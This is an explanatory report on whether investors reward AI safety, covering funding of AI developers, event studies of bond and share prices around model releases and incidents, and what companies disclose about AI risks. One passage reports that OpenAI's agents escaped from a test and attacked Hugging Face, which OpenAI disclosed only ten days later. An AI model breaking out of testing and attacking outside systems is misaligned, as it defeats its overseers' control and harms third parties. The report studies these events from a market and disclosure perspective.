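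PitchBook's method also gives little credit for demonstrations of capability and instead rewards capability that has already led to sales. Rolfes considers a benchmark lead a poor moat because it lasts so briefly. On February 5, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, well ahead of OpenAI's best model. Two weeks later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%. Capability still affects nearly every dimension of the method indirectly, since a weak model would not attract customers who stay and spend more.

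### What the largest backers are after

By February 2026 the five companies had raised about $313 billion. Rolfes estimates that the big cloud companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) supplied around 40% of it, to secure distribution and sell computing. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, supplied about 20%, to build national AI capability and spread their risks. The chipmaker Nvidia and the growth funds that buy in shortly before a listing supplied about 15% each. Traditional venture firms supplied only 5%, because of relationships with founders and the chance of a huge gain. Rolfes does not list safety as a motive. Researchers have studied due diligence at venture firms more than at other investors, but venture firms' small share suggests they had little say over the largest developers.

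Investors can make part of their funding conditional, as Amazon did with OpenAI. It committed $50 billion in February 2026 but paid $15 billion up front. According to Rolfes, the other $35 billion depended on OpenAI either achieving artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) or listing its shares by the end of the year. These conditions concern capability and finance. An investor could in principle also hold back money until a developer passed an agreed safety examination, provided the two sides could agree on what would count as passing.

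### Safe Superintelligence

If investors pay for safety at any company, it should be Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its only stated goal is to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and it has no plans to sell anything in the near future. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 智东西, traces its funding. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion the following spring. The second round valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no revenue.

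Observers explain this price mostly by pointing to Sutskever. Rolfes compares SSI with DeepMind because investors valued both on the quality of their teams. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that also had no revenue at the time, for an estimated $650 million in 2014. SSI's price was 49 times that. Rolfes suggests that either investors think Sutskever is worth 49 times what DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis was, or AI talent has become that much more valuable in a decade. According to 智东西, the Wall Street Journal attributed the valuation to SSI's outstanding reputation.

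Rolfes also calls SSI a bet priced on "optionality", and rough arithmetic shows how such a bet can make sense. Suppose SSI would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. A 3.2% chance of success would then make $32 billion a fair price, ignoring the years of waiting and the new shares SSI would issue along the way. Evidence of safe behaviour would raise the price only if it raised the chance of success or what SSI would be worth if it succeeded. An investor who thinks nobody will be able to sell an unsafe superintelligence therefore has a reason to care about such evidence, but one who thinks the first company to succeed will win everything may not.

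In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in SSI, which *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) called "a lab with no product". Press reports put the sum at $5 billion. Nvidia did make a technical check before investing, having obtained rare access to SSI's secret research. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Sutskever both then spoke about capability. Huang praised Sutskever's record going back to AlexNet, an image-recognition system that helped start the modern AI boom, and looked forward to new breakthroughs. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up.

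Nvidia also had a commercial motive. SSI had been running mainly on Google's chips, and 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, points out that the deal moved it onto Nvidia's. 余 guesses that concern for safety may also have played a part, because Nvidia was launching an alliance to share open-source AI security tools at the same time. That is possible, but Nvidia evidently did not make a mission like SSI's a condition of its support. It had struck a similar deal for money and computing power with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

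The mission may still have helped SSI, perhaps by attracting researchers or investors willing to wait. That effect can't be separated from the founder's fame by studying one company. A fair test would compare two laboratories with equally famous founders, only one of which is devoted to safety. Outsiders had no SSI product to test when they set these prices, so they were not paying for safety assurance. That could change, as Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that a product might be near.

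### What founders say investors ask for

Most AI start-up founders lack Sutskever's reputation and have to persuade investors some other way. The most detailed study of how they do it is *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies, seven of them in health care. The study is now dated, because the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT transformed the market.

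The founders said investors mostly lacked the knowledge to judge an AI system or had no interest in the technical details. When two founders presented the scientific merits of their products, investors dismissed the products as "science projects" or "high school projects". Another founder thought fear of missing out drove much of the interest, and said junior staff at venture firms dread a boss asking why they turned down the next Lyft (the ride-hailing company) and lost the firm a billion dollars.

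Outsiders wanted numbers, but often the wrong ones. One founder felt obliged to show accuracy of at least 90% and would change the measure to get there. The founder said people see a nine and don't ask what it measures. For example, a program that suggests several answers might include the correct one in its top three guesses 86% of the time and in its top five 91% of the time. Reporting the top-five figure gets the company past 90% without improving the product.

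A more troubling case involved a founder who had deliberately used varied data so that the product would work on new people and in new conditions. Competitors with narrow, uniform data could report higher accuracy, and side-by-side comparisons hurt the company's credibility. An investor comparing headline figures would have marked the company down, even though it had done more to find out how its system would handle unusual cases.

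Some founders looked for funding that suited their companies better. One, whose company had already refused client requests that made it uncomfortable, wanted investors who shared the company's values and would accept losing sales to keep to them. Six were wary of venture capital, and several raised money from the public through crowdfunding, which left them more control. But one interviewee admitted that turning money away is a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins add that Black, Latino and female founders raise less on average and so have less freedom to choose their backers.

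Winecoff and Watkins interviewed a small sample of founders, which they do not present as representative, and did not hear the investors' side. Founders who failed to raise money have a reason to think that investors didn't understand the science. The interviews are better evidence of how companies adapt their claims to an audience than of how often investors ignore safety. One health care founder's experience suggests that approval from the FDA, the US regulator of medical products, might work better than statistics. The founder had found customers "much more receptive to the FDA stamp than they are to stats".

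### Standard disclosures

Even revenue is hard to compare when companies choose how to report it. In July, investors seemed to be paying $34.10 for each dollar of OpenAI's annualised revenue and $20.50 for each dollar of Anthropic's. Rolfes pointed out that OpenAI was reporting net revenue and Anthropic gross revenue, which is larger. Cutting Anthropic's revenue by 30% to allow for this, as Rolfes suggests, raises its figure to about $29 and removes most of the difference. Companies that list on a stock market have to follow common accounting rules, which settle such questions.

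In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose standardised disclosures about AI risk that investors could use in due diligence, as could insurers, auditors and large buyers. The areas they want to standardise include a model's intended behaviour, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), interpretability (how far people can explain what happens inside a model), data and privacy, energy use, the allocation of computing power, and open-source practices. They argue that market incentives to reduce risk could also bring in money for safety research. They do not claim that markets alone would protect the public.

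The financial side of their argument rests on a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

An investor can value a product at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose one AI product has an expected return of $200 million and a standard deviation of $300 million, while a more predictable one has $180 million and $100 million. An investor with a λ of 0.05 values them at $185 million and $175 million and picks the first. An investor with a λ of 0.5 values them at $50 million and $130 million and picks the second. Tomei and colleagues think that λ falls during waves of enthusiasm for AI, when investors also underestimate how badly things could go. Better information would at least correct that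 underestimate.

The formula is a weak guide to safety, however. Its standard deviation counts unexpected gains as risk, just as it does unexpected losses. A 10% chance of gaining $5 billion has a standard deviation of $1.5 billion, while a 1% chance of losing $5 billion has one of about $0.5 billion, so the penalty for the possible gain is three times as large. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it, and that the formula may miss fines, lawsuits and ethical failures. Perfect disclosure would help investors estimate their own risk but would not make them pay for the risk to other people.

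Companies may also engage in "safety-washing", where they look careful without being so. Tomei and colleagues think insurance would discourage this. An insurer that believes a false claim has to pay for the consequences, while a reader of a disclosure form usually doesn't. A required number can easily lose its meaning, as it did when the founder swapped one accuracy measure for another. A developer could truthfully disclose that its model had passed 520 adversarial prompts without a failure, but Kaur's figures show that a model that fails once in 1,000 attempts would do that more often than not. A useful standard would have to specify the number of attempts, who designed them and what counted as a failure, and require the company to report every run, not just the best one.

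Companies can also back a claim with money. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover their losses, to keep up sales. An indemnity is a good signal only if the provider could afford to pay, and it does not protect people who never signed a contract.

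## How do stock and bond prices react to new AI capabilities and to AI failures?

Unlike PitchBook's scores, which reflect an analyst's view of what makes an AI company valuable, market prices reflect what investors pay. Economists have begun to measure how these prices move when a developer releases a new model or an AI system fails. They usually use event studies, which compare a price's movement around the date of an event with its likely movement had the event not happened.

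### How an event study works

The researcher first fixes the event date, the day on which investors could first have learned the news. Next comes the window, the run of trading days over which to measure the reaction. A window of [−1, +10] runs from one trading day before the event to ten days after it. The researcher then estimates what the share would have earned anyway, usually from its past relation to the whole market:

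expected return = α + β × market return

Here β is how much the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its usual return when the market doesn't move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and the cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the window.

If a share with no drift and a β of 1.2 falls 2% on a day when the market rises 1%, its expected return was 1.2% and its abnormal return is −3.2%. That stands out if the share's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5%. Over a 12-day window, the standard deviation grows to about 5%, which would hide an abnormal return of that size. Averaging the 12-day abnormal returns across 30 separate events brings the standard deviation down to just under 1%, so researchers prefer many events to one dramatic case.

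Real events rarely fit this scheme. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) ran into most of the usual problems when they studied US bond yields around model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* News can leak before a release. METR, an outside evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. Unrelated news can also affect yields around a release. GPT-4 and the first Claude both came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Releases can also be close together. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so the weeks after one model were often the weeks before another.

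An event study also measures only the reaction to what investors didn't expect. If they already think a model has a 90% chance of being excellent, its arrival should move prices by only a tenth of the value they place on an excellent model.

### The interest-rate argument

Andrews and Farboodi chose government bonds because a share price mixes beliefs about a company's profits with beliefs about how much people will value money in the future. The price of a risk-free bond depends only on the second. The idea of using interest rates to read investors' expectations of AI comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. A simplified version of the standard theory behind it is

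r ≈ ρ + γg + p

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and p is the yearly chance of an event, such as human extinction, that would make savings pointless. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With γ at 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% would add six percentage points to interest rates. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one point.

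Advanced AI should therefore raise long-term rates whether it turns out well or badly. But real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument. They thought this could be because such AI was unlikely within those decades or because investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

One objection, in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that different kinds of economic growth can affect interest rates differently. Having more of the goods they already have would make an extra dollar less useful to people. New kinds of goods might not have this effect, since people might save to afford them, and Andrews and Farboodi cite models in which this sort of growth leaves interest rates flat. Uncertainty about the future also tends to make people save more, which lowers rates.

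### Bond yields around model releases

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. The 2025 version covered 15, according to MIT Sloan. A bond's yield is the yearly return from buying it now and keeping it until it is repaid, so yields fall when prices rise. Around the releases, long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities and were still down six weeks later. A fall of that size raises the price of a 30-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 3%.

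To test whether chance could explain the fall, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of false release dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set. After adjusting for the many kinds of bond tested, they found that chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release. For windows of 30 days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

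They then divided the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved closer, with chance figures of 0.7% and 4%.

Faster AI progress coincided with lower interest rates, although the simple theory predicts higher ones. If that theory were right, the average release would have led investors either to expect annual consumption growth to be 0.049 percentage points lower or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions in that estimate would add up to 2.93 points, so investors would have to have started with an estimate of at least 2.93% a year, which is hard to believe of bond buyers in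 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi also find these sizes surprising and discuss other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares while the people whose savings set bond prices expect to become poorer. Or the newly rich might save much of their gains, partly in bonds. A third explanation, from Kung, Lustig and Paron in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that holders of government debt gain from economic growth, so good news about AI should make the debt more attractive. If the debt became more attractive because a US default seemed less likely, the cost of insuring against default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that cost.

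### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in that study were closed, meaning that the developer doesn't release the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) added open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, covering 24 closed and 23 open releases. In the simplest comparison, long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by about 10 around open ones. Across all 47, the effect was close to zero.

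A fuller calculation, which allows for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields, gave larger figures. These are the changes in 30-year yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it:

| | Closed releases | Open releases | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | down 13 to 18 | up 11 to 15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | down 7 to 10 | up 7 to 9 | 15 to 18 |

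The gap between the two groups was more robust than the rise around open models, which in several checks was hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Björkegren tested whether other differences might explain the gap, such as how well the models performed, how close they were to the best available, and whether the open ones came from China. None of these explained it consistently, and neither did Metaculus forecasts, which had mattered a lot in the other study.

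Open and closed models use similar technology, so if investors were responding only to greater capability, yields should have moved the same way after both kinds of release. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will profit from a model, or that open models lead more companies to borrow and invest. The two kinds of release may also have coincided with different economic news. These bond studies therefore don't establish that investors reward capability itself.

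### Which shares gain from a new model

Share prices would be a more direct measure of any reward for new AI capabilities, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in either the S&P 500 index or Nvidia's shares. An index can hide opposing movements in individual share prices, since a new model may help some companies and hurt others.

In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) used records of 380 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 models. They built a weekly measure of growth in AI use and calculated how closely each company's shares had moved with it over the previous 13 weeks. They then compared the fifth of companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use against the fifth whose shares moved least closely with it, around the dates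 of 29 releases from five leading developers and 36 from others.

The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% from the day of a leading developer's release to five trading days later. Adjusting for other known influences on returns cut this gap to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. From five days before a release to ten days after, the gap was about 3.5% for leading developers' releases and 2% for other developers' releases. Part of it appeared before the release, as one would expect if news had leaked or investors had anticipated it.

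That is reasonable evidence that important new models change what investors think other companies are worth, but it doesn't measure the reward for building one. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in the period covered, and the companies whose shares moved most closely with AI use often had little to do with AI development. Retail was the most exposed industry, while the average exposure for high technology was near zero. Borri and colleagues also found that the gap between the most and least exposed companies widened by about 0.34% a week in the weeks without leading releases, so much of it was unrelated to launches.

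### Why prices may reveal little about catastrophe

A trader who became convinced that AI would cause human extinction would have few ways to profit from that belief, because a bet that pays out after the disaster is worthless. The trader could borrow and spend now, or take a position and hope that other investors adopt the same view before the disaster.

Even if many traders acted on a belief that AI will cause extinction, interest rates could not be used to distinguish it from a belief in limitless abundance, because both push rates up. Andrews and Farboodi partly got around this by comparing the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds that mature on the same day. Both bonds would be worthless to people who were dead or could already have anything they wanted, so a change in the chance of either outcome cannot alter the ratio of their prices. The ratio did shift for longer-dated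 bonds around model releases, though the evidence is marginal, so changing fears of extinction cannot fully explain the fall in yields.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. If one developer's model killed everyone, the shares of its most careful rival would be worthless too. Investors therefore have no reason to value the careful company above the careless one because of that risk, even if they all understand it perfectly.

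Smaller changes in risk would be hard to detect in any case. By the formula above, an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly chance of extinction would raise interest rates by one basis point. That is a tenth of the average movement that Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 releases to detect.

### When investors worry about harm from AI

Most harms are survivable, and prices can reflect those. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) treated the launch of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as news about both risk and productivity. They excluded technology companies to study businesses that use AI rather than build it. They measured how well each company managed social risks by its existing ESG rating, a grade for environmental, social and governance matters.

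In their model, a company's yearly chance of a costly incident is

p = p₀ + ηz(1 − s)²

where p₀ is the chance without AI, z is how heavily the company uses AI, s is the quality of its risk management on a scale from 0 to 1, and η sets how dangerous AI is in careless hands. Moving from the worst management to the middle of the scale removes three-quarters of the added risk, and moving from the middle to the top removes only the last quarter. Investors should therefore mark down the worst-managed companies and make little distinction among the rest.

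Prices roughly followed that pattern. In the window [−1, +10], abnormal returns were −2.9% for the worst-rated fifth of companies and about +1% for the best-rated fifth. With other company characteristics held constant, the worst fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, while differences further up the ratings were small. The effect was stronger at companies more exposed to AI, and it came from the social part of the rating, especially data privacy and security. Options that insure against a very large fall in the share price also became relatively more expensive for badly rated companies. Analysts didn't change their profit forecasts, which suggests that investors were reacting to risk and not just expecting lower sales.

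A single date is weak evidence, though. The Federal Reserve chair gave a closely watched speech on interest rates the same day, and the window ended on the day of the Fed's December rate decision. Ceccarelli and Wang therefore repeated the test around November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Badly rated companies fell behind again, which makes coincidence less likely.

Ceccarelli and Wang's longer-term result is less convincing. In 2023 and 2024, among companies highly exposed to AI, buying the worst-rated and betting against the best-rated would have earned around 55%. They see this as the extra return that investors demand for bearing AI risk. But if investors had required a return of 5% a year, a 4% fall in price would have raised it to only about 5.2%. Most of the 55% must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from good news for those companies during the AI boom.

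The study is still the best evidence here that investors value care with AI. But they were valuing a company's general record on matters like customer data, where a mistake leads to fines and lawsuits. The ratings contain no evidence about how an AI model behaves in rare or hostile conditions.

### When an AI system fails

There are fewer studies of actual incidents. Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found an average abnormal return of −21.04% at five American financial companies after AI incidents, and a fall of 0.13% across the industry over three days. With only five companies, one could easily account for most of the average. For example, four falls of 5% and one of 85% would average 21%. Companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without, so some may have been in trouble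 for other reasons.

Jiang, Neyland and colleagues compared incidents by whether the company had warned investors beforehand. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about such risks, found that share prices reacted less when the company had given a warning. The surprise effect could explain this even if candour does not protect a company's value. Suppose an incident would cost a company 5% of its value. If investors had thought there was a 10% chance of it, the shares fall by about 4.5% when it happens. If a warning had already raised their estimate to 40%, the shares fall by only about 3%, because investors had taken off the other 2% earlier, and the total loss is 5% in both cases.

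Wang and Yen (2023), in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found higher share prices at companies that disclosed AI risks, particularly regulatory and security risks. The study compares price levels, not reactions to an event, so companies with more valuable AI businesses may simply have more to disclose.

Campos Martins's *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices* first finds the days when AI companies' shares moved sharply while other industries' shares did not, then identifies the news behind those moves. The triggers it lists are acquisitions, product launches, new versions, and regulation and policy, but not accidents.

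### Bard, DeepSeek and Hugging Face

On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot Bard with promotional material that included a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Two days later, its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value, Reuters reported. The fall doesn't prove that markets punish AI failures, although people often cite it as proof. The mistake endangered nobody, and investors had good reason to worry that Google was falling behind in capability, because Microsoft had announced a search engine with a more advanced chatbot the day before the fall. Andrews and Farboodi's list includes the date as an ordinary model release.

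The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 on January 20, 2025. Nvidia's shares held up for a week, then lost a record $589 billion in value on January 27, a fall that commentators attributed to R1, according to Björkegren. A three-day window around R1's release would have missed this fall. Google and OpenAI released new models on January 30 and 31, so the windows before those releases include it. The news was again about capability, but this time it hurt a leading AI company, because a cheap and capable model raised doubts about how much customers would keep spending on chips.

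The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the only one of the three cases that concerns unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the platform over the weekend of July 11, 2026. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) appeared at 6:23 p.m. in New York on July 21, after the stock exchanges had closed. Details were still coming out on July 29 (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face, OpenAI drops new hack details*). On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

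Nobody appears to have shown that the break-in or the lawsuit affected the share prices of OpenAI's listed partners or the price of OpenAI's own shares in private sales. An effect could have gone undetected, because OpenAI was not listed in July and a large partner's share price would move only slightly with OpenAI's value. A quarter of OpenAI, at its $840 billion valuation earlier in the year, would make up 7% of the value of a partner worth $3 trillion. If the break-in made OpenAI worth 5% less, that partner's shares should fall by 0.35%, which is well within an ordinary day's movement. Private sales happen irregularly, the parties need not publish the price, and a new funding round reflects months of other news.

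The lawsuit would be the better test because it could force OpenAI's owners to pay for harm to others. If OpenAI had a daily share price, a researcher could compare how it moved after the July admission and after the November lawsuit.

### Comparing the two sets of results

The 1.7% figure for a new model and the −21% figure for a failure measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that investors care far more about safety. The first is a gap between two groups of companies, most of which had no part in building the model, and the second is the loss at the companies where the incidents happened. Investors have also often anticipated a launch, so prices may already reflect much of its value. An incident usually comes as a surprise, but its date can be hard to establish. For nearly half of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, the only date available was the one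 in the database entry. They also linked OpenAI, which is unlisted, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, so event studies of listed companies miss one of the most important developers.

A more basic problem is that these studies don't test whether safety assurance earns money. A failure is proof of harm, while the counterpart of a successful capability demonstration would be evidence that a system is safe. None of the studies measures how prices react to the publication of a safety test, an audit or a safety commitment.

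Developers tend to publish safety results together with the model, which makes the market's reaction to those results hard to isolate. OpenAI released the safety document for GPT-6 Astra alongside the model, so even a perfect event study could not show which of the two had moved a price. Publishing the safety results a week before or after a launch would give researchers a separate date to study. Anthropic could now provide such a date, since its shares began trading in November 2026.

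## What do companies tell investors about harm from their AI?

Investors cannot price in harm they don't know about. Journalists uncover some AI failures, but the company responsible often knows first. US law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their main risks in public. Most do this in an annual report (the 10-K), update it in quarterly reports (10-Qs), and announce certain major events in between on Form 8-K. False or misleading statements in these filings can lead to fines or lawsuits, so companies have a reason to word them carefully.

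### Whose harm counts as material

Companies must disclose material risks, those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Whether a possible event is material depends on both its likelihood and its size. A 10% chance of a $100 million fine has an expected cost of $10 million. That would be serious for investors in a company worth $200 million, but investors in a company worth $3 trillion could ignore it.

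Lawyers call this standard financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales, so investors will hear about it. Under a rival standard, impact materiality, companies should disclose harm they cause to people even if it never costs the company anything. European sustainability reporting requires both kinds of disclosure, an approach called double materiality, but none of the ten topics in the European standards is specifically about AI.

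### More warnings, few details

In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk. The share was 58% in 2024, according to Vien's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (2025), and 72% by August 2025, according to *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) by the Conference Board, a business research group. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) used data as of December and raised the 2025 figure to 83%. In the August count, the most common worry was the company's own reputation, which 38% of companies mentioned.

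Smaller companies followed the same trend. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 10-Ks and found that the share of companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description. Some may face a real threat from other people's AI, such as fraud, while others may just have added a standard warning.

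The researchers then read the passages about AI in 50 companies' filings. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks and eight on competition, but only five on risks to society. None mentioned AI's effect on jobs or the environment, or the danger that a model might have harmful capabilities. The ten largest technology companies tended to attribute risks to misuse by others or to faulty data, and rarely acknowledged their own part. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe much of the language as boilerplate, though they had no systematic way to measure that.

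Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% did so in a way Jaworski classed as substantive. Seven reports in the whole collection disclosed actual harm. The models agreed only moderately with human readers on individual labels, so the 4.3% is a rough figure, but even twice that would be a small share.

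Investors can learn little from vague warnings about which companies are dangerous. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier cybersecurity research, which found that companies that warned of breaches were more likely to suffer them. That link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to warn of breaches regardless of their exposure, which made the warnings a poor signal in Spence's sense.

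The law may also encourage vagueness. Investors generally cannot sue a company for fraud just for saying nothing about a problem, although the SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules. A company takes a greater legal risk if it describes a problem as only a possibility after it has already happened. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had described the misuse of its users' data this way.

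### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies to find out whether companies warn of the harms that actually occur. They sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations, fraud and false information. Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the labelling, and a person independently labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings. The model's agreement with that person, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on passages.

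Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company registered with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after. The researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. This gave four categories:

| Category | Disclosed before? | Disclosed after? | Incidents | Share |
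|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Google's parent company Alphabet, illustrate the method. In one, a student asked the chatbot Gemini for help with coursework, and it told the student to die. In its January 2024 10-K, Alphabet had warned that its AI work might create risks related to "harmful content", one of seven problems listed in a single sentence. The next 10-K added an eighth, the violation of people's rights over their name and image, but did not change the words about harmful content. The incident therefore counts as covered, although an investor who read both filings would not have learned that it had happened.

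In the other incident, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Neither filing mentioned a matching AI risk, so the incident counts as missed. The researchers looked only at passages that name AI or an AI technique, so a general warning, such as one about competition law, would not have counted.

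### Which harms companies leave out

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system makes errors, behaves unreliably or comes under attack. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", such as disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to public information and the concentration of power. The figure for discrimination and privacy violations was somewhat under half. Even when companies disclosed a risk of system failure, they often described it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the broader group of AI safety failures and limitations, companies named no victim other than themselves in the relevant passages.

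The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, it fell only from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

Companies' own AI incidents do not seem to have caused the improvement. The researchers counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk. More than a quarter fell in the first three months of 2024, the first annual reporting season after the year ChatGPT became famous. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of the same type at that company. A new disclosure is therefore weak evidence about the company's safety record.

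Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta. Tesla warned that its vehicles had been in "accidents resulting in death or personal injury" and would be again. It has more reason to warn investors, because a carmaker can expect lawsuits and recalls after a crash, whereas US law largely protects a social network from liability for what its users post. Tesla's risks are also easier to disclose, because one warning about driver-assistance features covers many of its incidents, while Meta's incidents range from privacy violations to scam advertisements.

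Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk in 8 of 150 incidents. In December 2018 a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual report (10-K) before or after the accident. The accident may have been too small to be material for a company of Amazon's size.

### How far to trust the figures

Companies disclosed 62% of system failures beforehand, but 1% of social system harms. This gap is wider than it would be if companies had simply listed many risks at random. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, the rates expected by chance were 54% and 29%. The gap was nearly as large among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, so differences between companies do not explain it either.

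The 2% figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, companies still missed 42% of all incidents, but the share of social system harms they missed fell from 98% to 58%. In the broad groups, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as a warning about damage to public information. Keeping the two separate seems right, because a person who relies on a false answer may have a claim against the company, but the public has no claim for being badly informed.

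In other respects the method favours companies, because it can count an incident as covered when the filing matches it only loosely or not at all. In a sample of 94 covered incidents, Claude judged that the filing described the harm for the same kind of system in 46 cases, more than half of them Tesla's. In 43 others the filing made only a general statement about the company's AI, and in five there was no real match.

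The databases rely on press reports, so they miss failures that stayed private and include too many from large companies in English-speaking countries. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The study also leaves out companies that had no SEC filings, among them OpenAI, TikTok and Anthropic. Anthropic later published risk factors for its listing. About three-quarters of the recorded incidents involved no SEC-registered company.

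### When a filing mentions the incident itself

A report that something has gone wrong is much more useful to an investor than a warning about a type of risk. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) searched for such reports in company filings from the 12 months after each of 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies.

| Strongest disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
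|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

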